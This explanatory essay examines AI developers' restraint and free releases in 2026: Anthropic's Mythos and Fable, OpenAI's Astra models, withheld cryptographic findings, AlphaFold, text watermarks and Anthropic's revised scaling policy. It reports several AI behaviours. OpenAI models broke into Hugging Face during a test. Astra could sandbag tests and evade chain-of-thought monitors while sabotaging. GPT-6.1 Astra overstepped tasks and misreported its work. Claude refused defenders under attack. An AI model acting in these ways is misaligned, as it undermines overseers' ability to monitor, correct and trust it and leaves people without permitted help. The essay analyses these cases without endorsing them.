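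Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* attributed the danger to the same general improvements that other developers were pursuing, so rivals would probably reach this level too. To give defenders a head start, Anthropic let eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 other organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in important software.

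Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value, because it loses only the computing they consume unless the partners would otherwise have paid. Even at face value, they came to about 0.01% of the $965 billion at which investors valued the company in May. Anthropic also planned to charge the partners for further use, at $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they fed in and $125 per million the model produced. The larger cost was nine weeks of lost sales to everyone else, for which there is no public figure. If Anthropic was short of computing power, though, it may have had to start with a small group anyway.

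OpenAI's response reduced the danger of a race to the bottom. A week later it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refused fewer security requests but was open only to vetted users (Parameter, 2026). OpenAI had started its vetting programme in February, so it was not simply copying Anthropic. But it could have tried to win the customers Anthropic had turned away by offering them an unrestricted model, and it did not.

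The tightest restrictions did not last long. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners and said that the first group had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It also said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had yet developed. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public one week later.

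Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, with added safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 routes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. It also reroutes requests that could help a rival train a model on its answers, so the safeguards protect Anthropic's business as well as the public. Fable 5 cost twice as much as the company's previous top models.

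Marcus took the release as proof that the original alarm was hype. The April announcement gives some reason to doubt this, because Anthropic already said there that it wanted to sell models of this kind widely once it had safeguards. It also kept its promise not to put Mythos Preview itself on general sale. It continued to restrict the version with fewer safeguards, and in October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals. The timing is still awkward, because Anthropic was telling readers on 2 June that adequate safeguards did not exist, and a week later it alone decided that they were ready. Testers had been attacking Fable's safeguards for weeks before the launch.

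Outsiders could check the model's danger more easily than they could check what Anthropic gave up by holding it back. Anthropic published a 244-page account of the model, which *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* described as the company's first for a model it was not selling. Software maintainers repaired the flaws that Anthropic gave as examples. For many flaws that were still unrepaired, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a document but does not reveal it. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can confirm that they match the hash. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the independent developer Simon Willison found the risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off, even though he was not among the trusted partners.

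The danger was real, and the warning may also have been good advertising. Marcus says Anthropic's valuation jumped afterwards, which makes the restriction weaker evidence that the company made a sacrifice.

### An order from the US government

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after its launch because of a government order, not as voluntary restraint. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by shutting off both models for everyone. The government did not publish the letter containing the order, but a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

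Anthropic objected strongly in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government appeared to be worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration that exposed a few minor, already known flaws, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical evidence. The government's evidence is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which side was right about the danger.

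Anthropic had also resisted earlier requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic said it would let federal agencies test future models before release. Bove notes that it had a strong reason to improve relations with the government, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors would worry about a company whose main products the government could switch off.

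The episode makes it harder to tell why developers hold back later models. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reported that the White House and leading developers had met in early August over a new voluntary, unpublished framework for frontier models. A developer that delays a model after June 2026 may be acting out of concern about harm, or it may be trying to avoid an order like the one Anthropic received.

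### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced the delay of its Astra model on 7 August, a few weeks after two of its other models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. It said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But OpenAI was also obliged to slow the release, because its own framework required it and California's SB 53 gave that rule legal force.

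The company also paused some training runs for two weeks while it improved its security, and kept some of the largest runs for future versions of Astra on hold longer (Gonzales, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*). One large run restarted on 28 August, and some smaller experiments were still paused when Astra came out.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the delay. Selected organisations received it first, and other paying customers were to follow within days. The standard version refuses advanced hacking tasks, such as writing a program to show that an attack works. Outsiders cannot measure the delay exactly because OpenAI never announced an original release date. The gradual release annoyed customers, and TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that Sam Altman apologised. But OpenAI does not seem to have fallen behind its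 competitors. It said at the launch that Astra surpassed Anthropic's best models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

Profit alone would probably have led to part of the pause. After its models had attacked another company, OpenAI needed better security to reassure customers and limit its legal risk, whether or not it cared about harm to society. The extra monitoring of Astra is stronger evidence of such concern, because it adds to the cost of running the model for as long as the monitoring continues.

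The "Critical" label advertised Astra's power, but OpenAI also published unflattering findings. Its *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. When researchers told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes evaded monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI said Astra was still less likely to break safety rules in ordinary use. The company deserves credit for publishing this, but it released the model without solving the problem.

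Restricting models from helping with hacking can also hurt the people the restrictions are meant to protect. When Hugging Face was under attack, its defenders asked Anthropic's models for help, were refused, and turned to an open Chinese model instead, according to Fortune (2026). Attackers can also use open models, so a refusal does the most good when no comparable model is freely available. Giving vetted organisations access is supposed to solve this problem, but it helps only those that obtain access before they need it.

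### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that was nearly ready for release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly gave two reasons for the cancellation. In internal tests, the model did worse than its predecessor at asking permission before going beyond its task and at honestly reporting what it had and hadn't done.

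Advertising is a poor explanation for the cancellation. A model that can hack may seem powerful, but customers do not want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then hides it. The cancellation also came a day before OpenAI's annual conference for software developers, where the company would have preferred to show a new product. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, called the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

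But the same defects also gave OpenAI a business reason to cancel. A model that does things its users haven't authorised could delete a customer's files or spend the customer's money, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny for the Hugging Face break-in. Earlier that month it had promoted GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, so a less obedient successor would have undone an improvement it had just advertised. Liability and reputation could therefore explain the decision without any concern for outsiders. However, companies often sell software with known faults and fix it later, and OpenAI chose not to.

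The cost is uncertain. OpenAI lost the sales that the improved model would have brought, and presumably some of the money it had spent on training. But it had released two other new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, and customers could still use GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could also apply what it had learned to later models.

Outsiders also cannot check the test results, because the model was never released and, as Kanchwala notes, the original report did not identify the two evaluations. OpenAI can return to the model later, since it did not promise to abandon it permanently.

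### Secret weaknesses in cryptography

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI withheld details of research findings rather than a product. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and said they would not publish their methods. They had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks.

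The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. They also said the findings did not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind designed to resist attack by future quantum computers. Both companies will move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

The companies probably lost little by holding back. They gave up scientific credit, at least for now. The faster move will take money and staff, but it also protects their own systems. Security researchers commonly keep a flaw secret until others have had time to fix it, and a company that published a working attack on widely used cryptography could expect lawsuits and government action. The companies therefore had reason to hold back out of self-interest as well as concern for society.

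Anthropic had published other cryptographic work a few days earlier, a theoretical attack on some of the post-quantum algorithms. Independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*. The company published a result that put nobody in immediate danger and withheld one that might, as a careful developer would. The drawback was that the public heard about two different discoveries in one week and struggled to tell them apart.

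The statement advertised the power of the companies' unreleased models but gave outsiders no way to test it. The findings do have some independent support. On 2 December the National Security Agency, which helps protect US government communications, called for faster upgrades and cited private reports from AI companies. No public order required the companies to keep quiet, but they agreed the disclosure with the government, so it is unclear how much of the secrecy was their own choice. They opposed limits on further cryptographic research by American companies.

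The secrecy hurt other people. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes how people speculated in the absence of details, with some fearing that banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days. Bitcoin fell sharply, while shares in cybersecurity companies rose. More detail might have calmed people, but it might also have shown attackers where to look. Outsiders can't judge the choice to withhold it until they learn which algorithms are weak and how close the findings came to a usable attack.

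## What have developers given away that they could have sold?

Developers have given away predicted shapes for nearly every known protein, a method for marking AI-written text, and proofs that certain programs will not crash. All three have helped people who paid nothing, but no developer is known to have lost much revenue by doing so. Developers have been less generous when more money was at stake. DeepMind restricted a later version of its protein software that was more useful for designing drugs, and OpenAI held back a text watermark after a survey suggested it would drive users away.

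### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold, an AI system from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence, often about as accurately as an experiment.

DeepMind published AlphaFold's code in July 2021. That month it also opened a free database of predicted protein structures with EMBL-EBI, a publicly funded European institute for biological data. EMBL-EBI's *DeepMind and EMBL release the most complete database of predicted 3D structures* put the first release at more than 350,000 structures, covering the whole set of human proteins. *AlphaFold predicts structure of almost every catalogued protein known to science* (Stroe, 2022) reports that the partners expanded the database a year later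 from nearly 1 million structures to over 200 million. Anyone can use the data, even commercially, if they credit the source. DeepMind at first barred commercial use of the trained model, but lifted that restriction in January 2022.

*'The entire protein universe'* (Callaway, 2022) reported that about 35% of the predictions were as good as experimental results and another 45% were good enough for many purposes. That 35% amounts to more than 70 million structures, whereas experiments had produced about 190,000 by then.

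Stroe reported that in just over a year, more than 500,000 researchers from over 190 countries used the database and more than 1,000 papers cited it. In 2025, Google DeepMind put the number of users above 3 million. These figures measure use rather than benefit, which is harder to measure. Google DeepMind has also cited an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, in which scientists who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. Some of that difference may be because productive laboratories adopt new tools sooner.

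Nobody knows how much DeepMind could have earned by selling access. It would have faced a free competitor in RoseTTAFold, a similar but less accurate program that a University of Washington group published the same day DeepMind published AlphaFold's code. DeepMind had also trained AlphaFold on structures that other scientists had shared freely, so charging for the results would have caused resentment. And it gained a great deal of prestige, including a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for two of its scientists, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper. Still, DeepMind could have charged drug companies while giving universities free access, as many software firms do, but it chose not to.

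It made a different choice with AlphaFold 3 in May 2024.

| | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | Mainly the shapes of single proteins | How proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including possible drugs |
| When DeepMind released the code | With the scientific paper | Six months after the paper |
| Commercial use of the trained model | Allowed since January 2022 | Barred |

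At first, scientists could use AlphaFold 3 only through a free website. The site limited the number of predictions per day and did not let them test molecules of their choice, which is what a drug developer most needs to do. Hundreds of scientists protested that they couldn't check the published results without the code. DeepMind then promised to release the code for academic use, and did so in November 2024.

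Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that also belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet, was using AlphaFold 3 in its own research. In January 2024 it had signed deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis that brought in $82.5 million upfront and could bring in nearly $3 billion if the drugs succeed. DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli was unusually plain about the limits of the company's generosity, telling Nature that it had to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery. The restriction didn't protect Isomorphic for long, since MIT researchers released Boltz-1, a comparable model that anyone can use commercially, in the same month that DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code.

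Isomorphic already existed when DeepMind expanded the free database in 2022, so owning a drug business did not by itself stop the company from sharing openly. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI still offer the database for free.

### Watermarks for AI-written text

Teachers, editors and readers often want to know whether a chatbot wrote a text. They have no part in the sale of the chatbot, and some of its customers would prefer that they not find out. A watermark could reveal a chatbot's text through a statistical pattern in the choice of words, which readers don't notice but a computer can detect.

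A chatbot writes one token at a time, giving each possible next token a probability and then picking one partly at random. A watermark influences the pick. One simple method works as follows, if we treat each token as a word.

1. Before each new word, a program combines the last few words with a secret key and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red". The division looks random and changes from word to word.
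2. The model slightly raises the probability of the green words. If "big" and "large" fit equally well and only "big" is green, the model will choose "big" more often. If only one word fits, it will usually write that word whatever its colour.
3. To check a text later, a detector with the same key repeats the division at every word and counts the green ones.
4. Text without the watermark should be about half green. A much higher share suggests that the model wrote it.

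The detector measures how far the number of green words is above what chance would produce. If *g* of *n* words are green, the difference is (*g* − *n*/2) / (√*n*/2) standard deviations. For 140 green words out of 200, that is about 5.7, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million texts. For 14 out of 20, the share is the same 70%, but chance would produce at least that many about 6% of the time. A watermark can therefore identify an essay much more reliably than a sentence. Translating or thoroughly rewriting the text replaces the words that carry the pattern, so the share of green words falls back towards half.

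Google's version, SynthID Text, picks each word through a kind of tournament. The model draws several candidate words from its own probabilities, the secret key gives each a random score, and the higher-scoring word wins each match until one is left. The detector then checks for unusually high scores. Google tested the method on nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot and found that users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers about equally. In October 2024 it published the code for anyone to use.

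Google gave rivals a watermarking tool it might have licensed, though few would have paid for something their customers had not asked for. Google may also benefit if its method becomes the standard, and as a search company, it has its own reasons to want to recognise machine-written text. Watermarking Gemini was unlikely to drive many users away, because outsiders such as teachers had little means of detecting the mark. Google didn't offer them a detection website until May 2025, and then only to selected testers.

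OpenAI had a similar tool. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology*, citing The Wall Street Journal, described it as 99.9% effective on a long enough text. By August 2024 it had been ready for about a year, and one insider said releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button", according to The Decoder (2024).

OpenAI commissioned two surveys in April 2023. In one, people worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one, according to the Journal's report, quoted in Willison (2024). In the other, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the chatbot less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. People often overstate how they would react, and using a product less doesn't mean leaving it. Still, the two results together clearly show an externality, since the public would gain from the watermark and OpenAI would bear the loss.

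The effect of a watermark also depends on whether rivals add one. If OpenAI alone does, a student who wants to cheat can switch to another chatbot, so OpenAI loses a customer without helping the teacher. If every major developer adds one, OpenAI loses much less and teachers benefit much more. As with the race to the bottom, an agreement or a law could change the outcome.

OpenAI gave other reasons for waiting. In a statement quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, it said that the watermark resisted light paraphrasing but was weaker against translation or rewording by another model. It also worried about stigmatising people who use AI to help them write in a second language. Both objections have some force, but even a watermark that determined cheats can remove would catch careless ones. OpenAI had also released a far worse tool in January 2023, a detector that did not use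 watermarks. It recognised only 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones, and OpenAI withdrew it six months later because of its low accuracy.

OpenAI said in August 2024 that it was still considering the watermark while it researched alternatives, and it is not known to have added one to ChatGPT by the end of 2025. Starting in 2026, the European Union's AI Act requires developers to make AI-generated text detectable by machines as far as technically feasible. If OpenAI adopts a watermark now, it may be doing so to obey the law, so the decision will be weaker evidence of concern for teachers than it would have been in 2023.

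### Proofs for open-source software

Open-source software is free for anyone to use and change. Volunteers maintain much of it, and companies build their products on it without paying for its security. Hackers increasingly use AI to find its flaws. Anthropic has given selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos. It has also tried to make open-source software safer through formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property.

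Such proofs used to be too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and Theorem, a start-up, used Claude to verify parts of 123 open-source libraries, which contain code that other programs reuse.

OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service, feeds random inputs to open-source programs to see whether they crash, but random tests can miss a rare input that causes a crash. Anthropic and Theorem built on the service by restating the existing tests as mathematical claims that no input below a certain size would crash the program, and Claude wrote the proofs. A small, trusted program called the Rocq kernel checked every step, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude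 Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

The guarantee is narrower than "123 secure libraries" suggests. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), it covers 239 entry points, the places where the tests feed data into a library, and only inputs under 64 megabytes. It also assumes simplified models of the computer and the Linux operating system, and a program that does one thing at a time. A library that passes could still give wrong answers, or crash when another program uses it differently from the tests.

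The proofs also apply to code compiled for RISC-V, a type of chip few people have in their computers. The security firm Zellic is working on similar proofs for x86 chips, which are harder to model but far more widely used, according to *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026). For now, ordinary users probably benefit more from the bugs Claude found along the way. It prepared fixes for hundreds that earlier tests had missed, including a memory flaw in libexpat, a library for reading a common data format, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026). Fixes to the original code help people on any kind of chip once the maintainers accept them and users update.

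Anyone can rerun the proofs that Anthropic has published, but it is harder to judge whether they prove the right thing. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), the software researcher Alperen Keles argues that people still need to review the definitions and the model of the machine, and that a mistake in either can undermine the whole result. Keles credits Anthropic and Theorem with stating these limits.

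The work took a few weeks, and Anthropic and Theorem both had commercial reasons to do it. Theorem sells verification and, as VentureBeat reported, had recently raised $6 million. Anthropic sells the model that wrote the proofs and has acknowledged that the open-source projects it scans for flaws support much of its own infrastructure. Anthropic's rivals have similar reasons, and in this case competition for prestige produced more free security work. Less than three weeks later, Google DeepMind published proofs about the encryption code of the nonprofit messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved properties of the unmodified code for a type of chip found in most phones.

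### When a gift makes work for others

In October 2026 Anthropic also began offering open-source projects free security scans. It had already found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). By 2 November, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), the company had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew that 629 of them, about one in eight, had been fixed. Some of the reports were recent, and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without telling the company.

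Still, each report creates work for somebody, often an unpaid volunteer. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026), written by two GitHub employees, describes an effort in which GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Checking flaws takes more work than finding them, so a developer's willingness to check and repair them is better evidence of concern than the number it reports. Anthropic pays outside firms to check its findings, and it made its scanning service opt-in, so maintainers can decline the extra work.

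### Concern or cheap generosity?

DeepMind gave away AlphaFold, a tool for basic biology, but restricted its successor, which a sister company was using to design drugs. Because the same company made both choices, this is the best evidence that developers decide what to give away based on how much they stand to lose. Google and OpenAI are a looser comparison. They had similar watermarks, but OpenAI had survey results indicating that its watermark would drive users away, while Google had tests showing that its users didn't notice.

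The gifts are evidence that the developers had some concern for society, though DeepMind and OpenAI set it aside when they had more to lose. An indifferent company would have had little reason to spend money and staff time on a database for researchers who would never become customers. DeepMind could have kept the predictions private at no cost, as companies do with plenty of useful research.

The protein structures are useful even though, once DeepMind had computed them, letting one more scientist download them cost almost nothing. Any price would have shut out people they could have helped. The additions to the database included the proteins of 17 organisms linked to neglected tropical diseases, which mostly affect people too poor to be a profitable market for drugs. A scientist studying one of those diseases gets the same help whether DeepMind acted out of kindness or for prestige.

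Relying on gifts that cost developers little is a problem because a gift's cost to the developer has little to do with how much people need it. Biologists got the protein database because DeepMind could afford to give it away. Teachers may have wanted a reliable way to recognise ChatGPT's writing just as much, but OpenAI expected to lose users if it released one.

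## Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026 because it had concluded that if it paused alone, it would lose its place among the leading developers without making the world safer. Holden Karnofsky, who led the change inside the company, also says the original policy was badly designed. Critics reply that people had trusted the promise and that Anthropic gave it up shortly before it would have mattered. Nine months after the change, Anthropic announced that it had reached a danger threshold much like one that could have forced a pause under the old policy.

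### A promise in if-then form

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, becoming the first AI company with a safety framework of this kind. The policy required matching safeguards for any model that reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to stop training or releasing more powerful models until they were.

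Anthropic called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 required stronger defences than ASL-2 against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. The company left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined and hoped to fill in the details later.

Anthropic described its duty to pause in stronger and weaker terms. In an early statement quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, it wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. By May 2025, Anthropic was calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

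The promise also had exceptions. Karnofsky developed the idea of such policies in 2023 with the nonprofit METR. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) reproduces the escape clause that METR proposed. If a company believed that rivals rushing ahead posed unacceptably high risks, and had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation, "in some scenarios they may continue scaling themselves". It would then have to tell its employees, its board and governments that "their scaling is no longer safe".

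Anthropic's exception was at first narrower than METR's, but the company later broadened it. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the policy's second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was unconditional.

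### What the policy achieved

Karnofsky's clearest example of success is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical and biological weapons. The company built classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. To make them work, it had to change its products, handle complaints about harmless requests that the classifiers blocked, and get the partners that sell Claude to run the same checks. Karnofsky thinks the work would have stalled among teams with other priorities if the RSP had not made it a public goal. He is unsure it was worth the effort.

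A commenter on Karnofsky's essay disputes the success. They estimate that anyone can jailbreak any current model in about ten hours, which would hardly delay a serious attempt to build a weapon. But they admit to having spent only about five hours on the question.

Karnofsky calls the security results mixed. The policy led Anthropic to limit how much data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal something as large as a model's weights. He worries that this work took the place of many duller improvements that would have protected the company more broadly. Staff also disagreed about the goal. Some thought ASL-3 should stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available.

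Anthropic removed that ambiguity in May 2025 by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the standard. It argued that the dangers ASL-3 addressed did not depend much on theft by employees. That may be right, but Anthropic narrowed the rule in the same month it first put ASL-3 into force.

The policy also influenced others. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that laws in California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish one.

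### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic released version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, the same week as a Pentagon deadline in a dispute over military uses of Claude. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, so the deadline probably did not cause it.

| | Before | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | An implied promise to stop whenever safeguards were not ready | A promise to delay only if Anthropic clearly leads, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards |
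| ASL-3 safeguards | In force | Kept |
| Protecting weights from hostile states | Required at higher danger levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Thresholds for automated AI research | Two, the lower one being the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job | One, a doubling of the pace of AI progress |
| Plans for new safeguards | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals |
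| Public accounts of risk | Reports on particular models and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some models used only inside the company |
| Outside review | Expert advice on assessments | A public review, required only if a model is extremely capable and the published report is heavily redacted |

Anthropic also kept a way for employees to report violations anonymously and a yearly outside check on whether it had followed its procedures. It added a rule that both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public purpose, must approve decisions that rely on comparing its own risks with those of its rivals.

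The new version of the RSP no longer mentioned hacking, which the old one had listed as an ability under assessment. Six weeks later, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking. The RSP had no hacking threshold that could have required this, so a company can show restraint without a promise. But outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the policy, or objected under its terms if Anthropic had not held the model back.

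Anthropic has revised the policy four more times without restoring the promise. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit, according to Anthropic's (2026) notes on the changes. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews and veto the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3 revised a threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, in July, narrowed the research threshold and required the full Risk Report to go to at least 200 employees, rather than all staff with ordinary clearance. A page that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December still lists 3.4 as current.

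Anthropic calls the RSP voluntary and meets its legal duties through other documents, including a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. That framework has to contain only what California's SB 53 requires. A more ambitious promise in the RSP may therefore have no legal force, in which case Anthropic could drop it without legal consequences.

### Would a lone pause make anyone safer?

Anthropic bases its argument on the fact that the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

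But every developer can use this argument, and if they all do, none of them stops. Anthropic's rules require it to publish and justify any comparison with its rivals. This makes the argument harder to abuse, but the company still makes the comparison itself.

Williams and Freund accept that the collective problem is real, but argue that Anthropic should therefore have campaigned harder for regulation, the obvious remedy. They also think a pause would have been a credible warning that might have moved governments to act. Karnofsky thinks that, in the current political climate, a lone pause would instead make Anthropic "look deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. He also doubts that the whole industry could agree to slow down, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. He declines to name these companies, so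 readers cannot check this claim.

Karnofsky's prediction about governments rests on what he calls the "grey zone", in which a company can no longer show that a model is safe but can't show that it is dangerous either. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't make a strong case that the risk is low. But a model that passes these tests may not be able to help someone build a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were ambiguous. More powerful models had also appeared by the time such trials ended. He fears that a company that paused on evidence like this would seem to be raising a false alarm.

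This explains why a pause might fail to persuade others, but it is a weaker reason not to pause. Since October 2024, the old policy had required Anthropic to make the case that a model was safely below each threshold, so doubt was a reason to hold back. Anthropic did this in 2025 when it applied ASL-3 as a precaution, at what it called a reasonable cost. It gave up this approach for higher levels, where the precaution might have meant stopping altogether.

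### The pressure to deny a danger

Karnofsky's most original argument is that the promise made Anthropic's own judgement less reliable. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause for years. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked the relevant abilities or that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the temptation to make them.

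Anthropic's public notes show that one of those judgements had become hard to make. On 10 February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold for automated research, but said that confidently ruling out that it had was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later Anthropic removed that threshold in version 3.0. Crossing it would have required the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk that its models might pursue goals of their own, but would not in itself have required a pause. Anthropic had already published a report on much the same subject.

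A critic could accept Karnofsky's account of the pressure and still reject his remedy. If a company has strong reasons not to notice that it has crossed a line, someone else could decide whether it has. Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. Karnofsky replies that suitable reviewers are hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in the small field of AI safety and might donate to the nonprofits that could do the reviewing. He wants to gain experience with outside reviews before making them compulsory.

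### People who relied on the promise

Anthropic had always reserved the right to change its policy, but some employees described it as much more binding. According to the commenter on Karnofsky's essay, staff said more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast, and that outsiders should hold it to its thresholds. The commenter reports that employees also said Anthropic would pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers, and dismissed anyone who doubted it.

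Karnofsky concedes that the policy was easy to read as a binding promise and that "Anthropic is responsible for that." He says such policies were meant to speed up safety work and provide a model for regulation, and that a voluntary pause was never a main goal. Another reader of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* questions his consistency, since he once wrote a report recommending if-then commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that Karnofsky had not yet joined Anthropic when it made the promises, and asks how much the company had benefited from people's trust in them.

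The promise probably helped Anthropic hire. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, though he does not say how many had the RSP in mind. If some did, Anthropic benefited from its promise without ever having to stop work on a model because safeguards were late. It had spent money and effort on ASL-3, but the promise to pause was still untested when the company withdrew it.

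Karnofsky answers that waiting until the last moment would have been worse, because rivals would have learned that a company can scrap a safety rule as soon as it becomes inconvenient. He also rejects the idea that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, since this revision took a year of effort. Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to a similar view. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they feared that other companies would weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reports. Three rivals have also weakened or withdrawn their pledges to pause.

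### The threshold, nine months later

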